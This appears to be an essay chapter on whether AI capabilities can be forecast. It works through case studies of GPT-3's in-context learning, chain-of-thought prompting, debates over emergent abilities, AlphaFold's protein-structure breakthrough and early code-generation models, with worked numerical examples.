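Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognizes one it already knows. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that it is often recognition. They reasoned that a few sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, so the examples in a translation prompt must mainly indicate which task to perform. They tested this on a smaller GPT-3 model with French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. OpenAI's prompt format scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A bare prompt,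 with just the names of the two languages followed by colons, scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

This was one task, and other results suggest the opposite. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 had to remove random punctuation inserted between the letters of a word. It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with up to a hundred. Such strings are unlikely to be common on the internet, so the model probably learned something from the prompt. Both processes seem to occur, in proportions that depend on the task.

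Researchers have offered three main accounts of how in-context learning works inside the network. One, proposed by Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), is that the model makes an implicit Bayesian inference. Each document in the training data has a hidden theme or task, and predicting the next word well requires guessing what it is. Suppose a model initially gives a probability of 1% to "this is a list of French translations", and each example is ten times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternatives. The probability rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. Performance would improve with every example even though the model learned nothing new about French. Xie and colleagues showed that small models trained on artificial documents with hidden themes acquired in-context learning,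 although the documents did not look like prompts. It is harder to establish whether large models trained on real text do the same.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a more concrete mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). GPT models are transformers, networks with components called attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more probable. For example, if "Leo Szilard" has appeared once, the head makes "Szilard" more likely after the next "Leo". A head that matches similar items rather than identical ones could continue a pattern as well as copy it. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during a short period early in training, and that the models' ability to use context improves sharply at the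 same time. They showed that the heads were responsible in small models, but their evidence for larger ones was mostly correlational.

In the third account, the model carries out something like gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, without changing any weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) sets out this account, and a small example shows how it is possible. Suppose the prompt contains two pairs, (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the task is to predict *y* from *x* with a rule *y = wx*. Starting from *w* = 0 and using half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = −15. One step of size 0.2 gives *w* = 3, so the prediction for *x* = 4 is 12. An attention head can compute the same number directly. It multiplies the new *x* by each earlier *x* to measure their similarity, weights each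 earlier *y* by the result, and scales the total, which gives 0.2 × (4 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 6) = 12.

If this is right, the transformer learns the inner step of MAML without anyone designing it in. But von Oswald and colleagues trained their transformers on regression problems of this kind, which is closer to the meta-learning field's direct approach than to predicting internet text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a language model with seven billion parameters and found that they behaved differently; for instance, the order of the examples affected them to different degrees.

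More recent work has also narrowed the role of induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt disabled different heads in twelve language models. Few-shot performance, especially in the larger models, depended mainly on function vector heads, whose output encodes the task (such as "give the opposite"). Many of these had been induction heads earlier in training, so the simpler induction mechanism may be a stage in the development of function vector heads. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents in-context learning as a way of activating knowledge from pre-training, but lists how it emerges and why it works as topics to explore.

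All three accounts came after GPT-3. In early 2020 nobody could explain how a network performs a task from examples in its prompt, and in late 2026 the explanation is still incomplete. "Nobody knows how" was true before the capability arrived, when it arrived and for years afterwards, so it could not have helped anyone predict the date.

### Step-by-step reasoning

GPT-3 could also work through long calculations step by step when OpenAI released it, but the company's own tests had not revealed this. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so to give an answer immediately it has to complete every step of the calculation within that limit. Writing out the steps lets it use its intermediate results as it continues.

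Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, gives a simple model of how smaller, clearer steps help. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it reaches the correct answer 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59% of the time. If smaller, clearer steps raise the success rate on each step to 99%, it reaches the correct answer 95% of the time. Gwern suggests that a model might have to be more than ten times as large to improve that much from size alone.

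Most accounts credit this technique, chain-of-thought prompting, to a paper that Google researchers released in January 2022. They added worked solutions to the prompt, with the reasoning written out. On a set of school-level math word problems, this raised the score of Google's largest language model from 18% to 57%, above the previous record of 55%. According to Google's *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (2022), the method works in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Another group soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question helped even without worked solutions.

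But users had found the basic idea in 2020. Gwern dates the discovery to July, among early customers of OpenAI's API and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. A player would set up a dialogue with a fictional character and ask the character to work through a math problem one step at a time. GPT-3 often solved problems in the dialogue that it got wrong when asked directly.

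Other evidence supports Gwern's dating. In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell credited the technique to a blog post by Zachary Robertson and to experiments by a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, so it predates Google's paper by at least eleven months. Robertson's post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, describes using AI Dungeon to lead GPT-3 through adding up a list of numbers. The model first explained how to split the job into steps. Robertson then ran two copies, one to pick out the next number and one to keep the running total.

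The early versions were clumsier than later ones. Robertson had to supply much of the structure and correct mistakes, and a commenter remarked that much of the result in such demonstrations may come from the human. Another reader tried the same opening and got a muddled answer. Google's researchers tested the method systematically and showed that it worked without a person steering each step. The players used the method first, but that doesn't show that the researchers got the idea from them.

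The delay matters more to a forecaster than the credit. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the chain-of-thought paper came about a year and a half after GPT-3's, so a model that was already public turned out to be much more capable than people had thought. In the meantime, someone who tested GPT-3 on word problems in the standard way would have reported that it could not do them. A forecaster can therefore miss a capability by testing the right system with the wrong prompt, as well as by overlooking a research program. Gwern's rule is that sampling from a model can prove that it has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it.

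Developers now train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agreed that this improves accuracy but cautioned that the written reasoning may not reflect what happens inside the model.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If new abilities appear abruptly as models grow, even a forecaster who watches the right systems may get no warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues raised this possibility in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic. GPT-3's few-shot scores on two-digit addition show the pattern. The four smaller models in the table score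 2.0%, 4.5%, 11.9% and 55.5%, and the largest scores 100%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness usually comes from the scoring. OpenAI counted a sum as correct only if every digit was right. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily with size. If errors on different digits are independent, the chance of getting a five-digit answer fully right is the accuracy per digit raised to the fifth power.

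| Accuracy per digit | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The left-hand column rises in nearly even steps, while the right-hand column stays low and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models with a measure that gives partial credit, most of the apparent jump became a smooth climb. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. They also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

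OpenAI's choice of model sizes also exaggerates the jump. GPT-3 is thirteen times as large as the next largest model, so a gradual improvement between the two would look sudden. Scores rise much more evenly on TriviaQA, where most questions require recalling one fact rather than getting several steps right.

The reply does not account for every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their prediction error rather than their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the error fell below a certain level, then improved, even under smooth metrics. The formation of induction heads also looks like a real change within the network, although it happens as a single model trains rather than between models of different sizes.

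In practice, a metric that gives no partial credit may also be the one that matters, since a user who needs a correct sum has no use for one with four digits out of five right. Partial credit lets a forecaster see improvement before an ability becomes useful, but only if the forecaster already has the task in mind and measures it. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore weaken the case that abilities are unpredictable in principle, but their argument is less help in anticipating an ability that nobody had thought to test, as with step-by-step reasoning.

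### Where a forecaster would have looked

A forecaster might have been asked in May 2017 whether a system would be able to perform new language tasks from a few examples within three years. A careful search would have found matching networks and MAML, so the forecaster could not have argued that nobody was working on the problem. The forecaster would probably have argued instead that progress was slow, and the visible evidence supported this. Most of the work concerned small image-classification problems, and even a year later the record accuracy on miniImageNet was only between 50 and 60 percent. But those scores were a poor guide, because the capability did not come from the methods they measured. The argument from slow progress failed because it depended on the assumption that a capability arrives only through work aimed at it.

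OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 gave readers a better clue. GPT-2 was the kind of crude early version that Christiano's reasoning predicts, and it appeared fifteen months before GPT-3. But readers still had to guess that a system that answered only 4% of factual questions correctly deserved more attention than the specialized systems that easily beat it.

This case is hard to count in a base rate because the result depends on how the capability is defined. A visible program on "learning a new task from a few examples" existed four years before GPT-3. For "performing a language task from a prompt, without training for that task", the closest earlier program was the ten-task project of 2018, which still relied on labeled data, and an outsider looking five years before GPT-3 would have found little. A forecaster who picks the definition afterwards can make the same history count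 for or against the argument, which is a reason to write the definition down before starting the search.

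## Protein structure prediction

Protein structure prediction is easier to count than in-context learning, which people can define in more than one way, because researchers agreed on a public test of it in 1994 and have used that test ever since. Dozens of groups worked on the problem openly, so its history cannot refute the argument from absence, but it is relevant to the argument from slow progress and to the assumption that the people to watch are the specialists already in the field. In 2020 a newcomer, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reached an accuracy that a leading specialist had not expected until the end of the decade.

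A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence quickly from DNA, but finding its shape takes months or years of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimenters had determined the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known sequences. For more than fifty years, scientists had wanted to compute the shape from the sequence instead.

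### A blind test

According to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (2020), methods for predicting protein structures from the 1980s and 1990s often looked good in published papers but failed when other scientists tried them on other proteins. John Moult, a computational biologist, co-founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994 to find out which methods worked.

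Every two years, CASP's organizers release the sequences of about 100 proteins, or parts of proteins, whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet made public. Teams have several weeks to submit each prediction. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing which team made each prediction. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* (2016) calls this standard of assessment unmatched in many areas of science.

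The usual score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and measure how far each residue (each amino acid in the chain) is from its correct place. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

GDT_TS = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

P<sub>1</sub> is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström (Å) of the right position, P<sub>2</sub> the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If a prediction puts 40% of residues within 1 Å, 65% within 2 Å, 85% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, its score is (40 + 65 + 85 + 98) / 4 = 72.

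In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competes in CASP, wrote that a random prediction scores about 20 and one that gets the overall shape roughly right scores about 50. At about 70 the overall shape is accurate, and above 90 the small details are also right. Chemistry World (2020) reported that CASP treats a score of around 90 as competitive with experiment.

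### From related sequences to distances

For roughly ten years before the 2012 contest, the best scores on proteins with unfamiliar shapes hardly improved. AlQuraishi described the period in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) as one of almost absolute stagnation. A forecaster who looked at those scores in 2010 would have been correct in predicting no solution within five years, but not within ten.

The stagnation ended when researchers learned to extract information about a protein's shape from its evolution. A doctoral student who attended the 2020 conference gives an example in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* (2020). Suppose a negatively charged amino acid sits next to a positively charged one in the folded protein, and their attraction helps hold the fold together. If a mutation makes the first positive, the two repel and the protein may no longer fold. A second mutation that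 makes the other negative repairs the damage. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together.

Researchers can detect which positions in a folded protein touch by lining up the sequences of related proteins from many species. Suppose position 12 is negatively charged in 600 of a thousand sequences and positively charged in the other 400, and position 87 nearly always has the opposite charge. The two positions are probably in contact, although they are 75 places apart in the chain. Enough such contacts determine the protein's shape.

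Researchers had tried this in the 1990s with statistical models that were too simple. Better models arrived around 2011, but the method also needs many related sequences, and most of the hard targets in the 2014 contest had few. The method's power became clear only in 2016, when genome sequencing, which biologists pursued for many other reasons, had supplied far more sequences to compare.

The next precursor came from image recognition. In 2016 the group of Jinbo Xu, a computational biologist in Chicago, applied deep convolutional networks, which are many-layered neural networks widely used to recognize objects in pictures. Xu's group treated the table of paired changes as a picture, in which the brightness at row 12, column 87 shows how strongly those two positions vary together. The network could then use the whole picture to judge each possible contact, instead of considering each pair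 separately. AlQuraishi considers this the first real impact of deep learning on the field.

A contact is either present or absent, and is usually defined as a distance under 8 Å. Shortly before the results of the 2018 contest, Xu released a paper on a network that predicted distances instead. The network assigned a probability to each range of distances, but the separate program that built the structure received only the most probable range. DeepMind, entering CASP for the first time with a system called AlphaFold, had independently arrived at the idea of predicting distances and used all the probabilities.

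A made-up case shows why that helps. Suppose a network gives residues A and B a 90% chance of being 8 Å apart and a 5% chance of being 10 Å apart, while for C and D the chances are 40% and 35%. A program that receives only the most likely distances will aim for 8 Å in both pairs. If no shape allows both, it has no information about which pair to adjust. AlphaFold turned the probabilities into an energy, which is lower for more probable distances. If the energy is the negative logarithm of the probability, moving A and B to 10 Å apart raises it by ln(90/5) ≈ 2.9, but moving C and D to 10 Å apart raises it by only ln(40/35) ≈ 0.13. The shape with the lowest energy therefore keeps A and B 8 Å apart and puts C and D 10 Å apart.

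AlphaFold found that shape by gradient descent, adjusting the structure step by step to reduce the energy. Specialists had long assumed that this stage required an elaborate folding program. DeepMind's team had assumed so too and switched to the simpler method only halfway through the contest.

### Ten newcomers and several hundred specialists

AlphaFold won in 2018. AlQuraishi estimated that its gain in accuracy was about 1.8 times the field's usual gain between recent contests. The second-best entry, from Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly the usual amount.

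AlQuraishi thought this large step had been within the specialists' reach. He attributed about half of AlphaFold's gain to simple ideas and half to excellent engineering. Xu's group predicted distances but used a basic folding method, while Zhang's had one of the best folding programs but used only contacts. He thought the two groups together knew enough to build something that might have rivaled AlphaFold. They didn't combine their work because groups in the field typically kept their methods to themselves until each contest ended.

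DeepMind had about ten people on the project, compared with a few hundred researchers in dozens of academic groups. But those ten could share results every day, while the academic groups learned from one another every two years. Universities also had few professional software engineers, and their students and junior researchers kept leaving. Progress in the field was therefore slow partly because of how it was organized and partly because the problem was hard, and a forecaster who looked only at the scores could not have told how much each contributed.

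The view that effort goes where there is opportunity fits pharmaceutical companies poorly. Knowing a protein's shape helps in designing a drug that binds to it, yet AlQuraishi, who knew many people in the industry, saw no sign that any large drug company had seriously worked on prediction methods. If they stayed out because experts thought the problem was intractable, the experts were wrong. But the companies may have had other reasons. AlQuraishi later pointed out that most of the cost of a new drug comes well after the stage where a predicted structure helps, so a company could reasonably have stayed out even if it expected a solution soon.

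### A specialist's forecast

In 2018, AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend, including AlphaFold's result, continued, the field might reliably predict proteins' overall shapes in about four years. He doubted that it would continue without new concepts. He also suspected that people had left the conference too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

AlQuraishi later recalled expecting a median score between 70 and 90 in 2022, and scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. He had not published the second forecast, so it rests on his memory. Still, his account is more credible because he was reporting a large error, whereas people recalling old forecasts are usually tempted to make themselves look wiser.

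Other researchers in the field were also surprised. Janet Thornton, a structural biologist and former CASP assessor, told Nature that she had begun to think the problem would not be solved in her lifetime. The Oxford student had chosen it for a doctorate, assuming a solution was several years away, and wrote after the conference, "I may now need to change topics."

AlphaFold 2's median score in the 2020 contest was 92.4. Shortly beforehand, AlQuraishi had heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, but he still guessed a median of about 80. He had expected this progress to take about ten years from 2018, but it took two.

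AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets. The first AlphaFold had done so for about a third, and in most years the top groups were nearly level. Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. For targets of moderate difficulty, Moult put its score at around 90 and the best other team's at about 75. Jumper and colleagues report a median error of 0.96 Å in the position of the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next-best method.

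The assessors found that year's targets harder than those of previous contests, so an easy set of proteins can't explain this. The predictions were also useful outside the contest. The laboratory of Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had tried and failed for a decade to solve the structure of one protein. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a guide, the laboratory worked out the structure from its existing X-ray data in half an hour.

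### How AlphaFold 2 works

John Jumper, who led the project, said that the team first tried to improve the 2018 system and "hit the wall", then designed a new one. Two of the changes that Jumper and colleagues describe matter most here.

Earlier methods reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of positions before any network processed them. This discarded patterns involving three or more positions and mixed informative sequences with irrelevant ones. AlphaFold 2 keeps the sequences themselves and processes them with attention, the mechanism that transformers use. The network can weight some sequences more than others and change those weights as it develops the predicted structure.

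The network maintains two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues, describing how they relate in space. Over 48 rounds, the network updates each table using the other. When it updates a pair, it also uses the pairs that form a triangle with it, because distances have to be consistent. If residue A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 Å apart. Another part of the network then converts the tables into positions in space. It treats each residue as a separate piece, starts them all at the same point, and moves and turns them into place. The pieces don't have to stay connected in a chain as they move, so the network can correct one region without disturbing the rest. The network then feeds the result back in as input and repeats the whole process three times.

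The other change was end-to-end training. In 2018 DeepMind trained the network to predict distances and used a separate procedure to build the structure, so errors in the finished structure were never used to correct the network. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind trained every part of the network to reduce the error in the final positions of the atoms.

| Year | System | What the network predicts | What produces the structure |
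|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Xu's contact network | Which residues are in contact | A separate folding program |
| 2018 | Xu's distance network | The likeliest distance for each pair | A separate folding program |
| 2018 | AlphaFold | The probability of each distance | Gradient descent on an energy |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | The positions of the atoms | The network itself |

DeepMind also had the network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences whose structures were unknown, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. Jumper and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that many contributed to the accuracy, so there was no single missing insight for a forecaster to wait for.

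The final training run took about eleven days on 128 of Google's specialized processor cores. DeepMind equated these to 100 to 200 graphics processors, while the two strongest academic groups said they had used about four. This 25- to 50-fold difference let DeepMind test in hours what would have taken an academic group weeks. The Oxford student did not think that computing power alone explained the result, and estimated the total cost of computation, including failed experiments, at several million dollars. That is a lot for a university laboratory but little for a large technology company, so an outsider watching for unusual spending would probably not have noticed it.

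### Why the forecast failed

AlQuraishi was about as well placed as anyone to predict this. He had built the first end-to-end model for protein structure, though it did not compete well with methods that used related sequences. He had also spent two years on networks that, like part of AlphaFold 2, work directly with atoms in three-dimensional space. He misjudged how quickly someone would make these ideas work together.

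AlQuraishi's forecast was good as a prediction of what the existing groups would do. He had expected a median error of about 4 Å by 2022, and he noted that the next-best group in 2020 was roughly in line with that. But the best academic groups had by then adopted many ideas from DeepMind's 2018 system. Without DeepMind, they would probably have been further behind, so even his slower forecast may have been slightly optimistic about what the specialists would have achieved alone.

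He could extrapolate their progress because their methods changed gradually. DeepMind's second system was a new design, and its results did not lie on any curve that included the first. One team of newcomers was enough to break the assumption that the current pace would continue. (One famous case can't show how often newcomers do this, which is a question for wider studies of outsiders in science.)

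AlQuraishi's own explanation is that structure prediction changed from a scientific problem to an engineering one when AlphaFold 2 showed that a solution existed. Competent experts know which pieces an engineering problem needs, even if assembling them is expensive, but nobody knows the path to solving a scientific problem, which may take a year, a decade or a century. He also thought structure prediction had turned out to be easier than specialists believed. His experience fits Yudkowsky's point about experts just before a breakthrough. AlQuraishi had studied the problem for over a decade, but two years before it was solved, his sense of its difficulty was still a poor guide to when that would happen.

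### What a forecaster could have seen

Most of the ingredients of DeepMind's system were public. The Protein Data Bank, an open archive that laboratories had contributed to for decades, held about 170,000 structures. In 2016, *Blind Evaluation* already listed contacts inferred from evolution among CASP's successes. The attention mechanism had transformed language processing, and other groups were beginning to apply it to protein sequences. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) stresses that DeepMind built on decades of experimental work and on statistical strategies that others had developed gradually.

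The strongest clue was the 2018 contest, in which a small team with little background in biology beat the whole field at its first attempt. The team belonged to a company with far more computing power than its rivals. The problem also suited such a team unusually well, since it had a clear score and plenty of data, and by the late 2010s it was mostly a machine-learning problem. The first AlphaFold was the mediocre version that, in Christiano's argument, comes before an excellent one.

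But nobody outside DeepMind could have predicted the size of the next advance from this evidence. CASP gave the public one reliable measurement every two years, and between the 2018 and 2020 contests DeepMind replaced its design with a new one. A forecaster who revised their expectations sharply after the 2018 result, as AlQuraishi did, would still have expected a median score near 80 at best.

DeepMind also withheld most of its methods at the conference in late 2020. Two years earlier it had given two detailed talks, and many groups could reproduce its results right away. AlQuraishi complained that the 2020 presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". He inferred from the slides that the system processed raw sequences, was trained end to end and refined its structures in three dimensions, but he could not say how the parts fit together. The full description appeared in July 2021. The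 delay could not affect forecasts of the capability itself, since the results were already public, but it mattered more for predicting how soon other groups would catch up.

This case favors the argument from absence for the purpose of the base rate. A forecaster who looked for research programs in late 2015, five years before AlphaFold 2, would have found dozens, so the argument would not have applied. The forecaster would not have found the team that succeeded, however. AlQuraishi put the length of DeepMind's project at about four years, so it had barely begun by then, if at all. A search can therefore correctly establish whether anyone is working on a capability but provide little evidence about who will achieve it.

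### What remained unsolved

CASP's organizers declared the problem solved for single protein chains, which is a narrower claim than the many headlines that said "protein folding" had been solved. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a protein ends up in, but not how the chain moves to get there. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy falls sharply when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available, and that it is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins.

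AlQuraishi made two further forecasts in 2020. He considered predicting the structure of several proteins bound together an engineering problem, and expected it to be easier than predicting single chains had been. He thought predicting the process by which a protein folds was much harder, because there was almost no experimental data to check predictions against and no clear measure of success. He did not expect comparable progress on it within five years.

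Both have held up fairly well. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs extended the method to interactions between proteins and other molecules in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024). CASP now also covers alternative shapes of the same molecule and complexes with small molecules, according to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025). Protein motion remains difficult. *Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences* (2026) lists dynamics and flexibility among the things that static predictions do not fully capture. So a specialist who badly misjudged one problem judged the neighboring ones well. The problem he rightly called distant lacked the data and the clear score that had helped DeepMind.

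At the 2026 contest in Rome, a joint team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single chains. According to the Xinhua news agency report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), the team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best result. This is the kind of engineering AlQuraishi had in mind.

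Language modeling has become another route to predicting protein structure. Biohub (2026), a biomedical research organization, released a structure predictor called ESMFold2, which builds on a model that learned from about 2.8 billion protein sequences, much as GPT-3 learned from text. General-purpose AI models have also acquired some of the same abilities. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets.

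Whether these are by-product capabilities depends on what the models were trained on. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginning of little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Anthropic's latest Claude models could predict it and OpenAI's models could not, which suggests that Anthropic's training data included many protein sequences. An ability that comes from such data is less surprising than one that emerges from ordinary text. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang argues that general models mostly remember proteins rather than work out how they fold.

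AI coding agents are still well behind specialized systems. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on structures from the 2024 contest, without any specialized neural network. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, which is about enough to get a protein's overall shape right. Without the databases, its mean was 24.1, barely above a random prediction. Even with the databases, the agents scored less than half as well as AlphaFold 3 on proteins for which a search found no similar known structure.

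## Code generation

The coding agents in that protein test developed from an ability that nobody had set out to train. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-3 could write short programs. People had been trying to automate programming since at least the 1960s, but many of them did so by searching for programs in small artificial languages.

### Searching small languages

That field is called program synthesis. In one common version, a user supplies a few inputs with the outputs they should produce, and the system looks for a program that fits them all. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) splits this task into finding programs that fit the examples and choosing one if the system finds several.

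Microsoft Excel includes a system of this kind, called FlashFill. Suppose a column contains people's names, and a user types "Szilard, L." next to "Leo Szilard". One program that fits this example takes the last word, then adds a comma, a space, the first letter of the name and a period. A program that takes the second word instead of the last fits equally well, but it would turn "Patrick Maynard Stuart Blackett" into "Maynard, P." FlashFill therefore ranks the candidates, using scores learned from problems with known solutions. An efficient algorithm can search all the possible programs because they are written in a small language that only joins pieces of text together.

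DeepCoder applied the idea to lists of numbers. One of its examples has the input −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 and the output −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. Four steps lead from one to the other:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the numbers below zero | −17, −3, −5, −9, −8 |
| Multiply each by 4 | −68, −12, −20, −36, −32 |
| Sort | −68, −36, −32, −20, −12 |
| Reverse | −12, −20, −32, −36, −68 |

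The output contains clues to the program. Every number in it is negative and divisible by 4, and the numbers run in decreasing order. Balog and colleagues trained a neural network on automatically generated programs to estimate from such clues how likely each of the language's 34 building blocks was to appear in the program. A conventional search then tried the most likely blocks first and added others only when those failed.

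Suppose that the time needed to find a program of *T* steps from *C* building blocks is proportional to *C<sup>T</sup>*, a simplification Balog and colleagues also used. With all 34 blocks, a four-step search takes 34<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.3 million, units of time. With only the six blocks this program needs, it takes 6<sup>4</sup>, or 1,296, about a thousand times less. In their experiments, the network sped up many searches by a factor of ten to a thousand.

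But the number of possible programs still grows exponentially with length. DeepCoder's language allowed about two million programs of three steps and about ten billion of five. At that rate there would be more than 10<sup>19</sup> programs of ten steps, and ordinary software has thousands or millions of lines. The language also didn't let programs define their own loops, and allowing this would have made the search even harder. Balog and colleagues acknowledged that their system could solve only the simplest problems on programming-competition websites.

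There were two other obstacles besides the search. Input-output examples work well for specifying a function that rearranges a list, but five of them could not specify a web browser. And because nobody writes programs in DeepCoder's language, the system could not learn from the large amount of code already published in ordinary languages.

Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write out the whole program one token at a time, which is closer to the method that eventually worked. It kept up with the other techniques only on programs of one or two steps. They did not rule out that a more sophisticated version would do better, and they hoped to add descriptions in plain English later. A forecaster in 2016 could therefore have found the right idea in print, along with an experiment suggesting that it was weaker than the other techniques.

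### From GPT-3 to Codex

GPT-3's training text included code, often with an explanation beside it, so learning to predict that text taught the model something about how descriptions correspond to programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that in OpenAI's early tests, GPT-3 could write simple programs from docstrings, the short English descriptions at the top of a function. The paper calls this ability rudimentary, but exciting because GPT-3 was "not explicitly trained for code generation".

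OpenAI then built a model for the purpose. Chen and colleagues took GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of code in Python, a widely used programming language. The code came from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The result was Codex, and a version of it powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. (OpenAI later reused the name Codex for its coding agent.)

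To measure the result, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems by hand, since GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem gave the model a function's name and description, and the model had to write the function. Chen and colleagues counted a function as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Comparing the function's text with a reference solution would not have worked, because two correct programs can look completely different and a single wrong character can make a program incorrect.

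GPT-3 solved 0% of the problems. GPT-J, an openly available language model whose training data was 8% code, solved 11.4%. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each problem, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each, only one of which had to pass.

Estimating the second kind of score takes some care. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a problem and *c* of them are correct. The chance that a random selection of *k* of these programs includes at least one correct one is

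pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* come from the *n − c* failures. With 10 programs, 2 of them correct, and a selection of 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections, and C(8, 5) = 56 contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. A simpler method would take the success rate of 20% and compute 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67, but Chen and colleagues showed that this is biased. They generated 200 programs for each problem and averaged the formula's result across all 164.

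The scores with 100 attempts apply to a user who has tests and can discard the programs that fail them. Without tests, the user has to guess which program is right. A version of Codex with extra training on correct, self-contained functions solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used tests to choose from 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when they chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability. A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if its work is easy to check, as it often is in programming.

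Results for different models show how much the dedicated training added. (The detailed results give slightly different figures for GPT-J and for Codex with 100 attempts from the headline ones.)

| Model | Parameters | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabnine | not given | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
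| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

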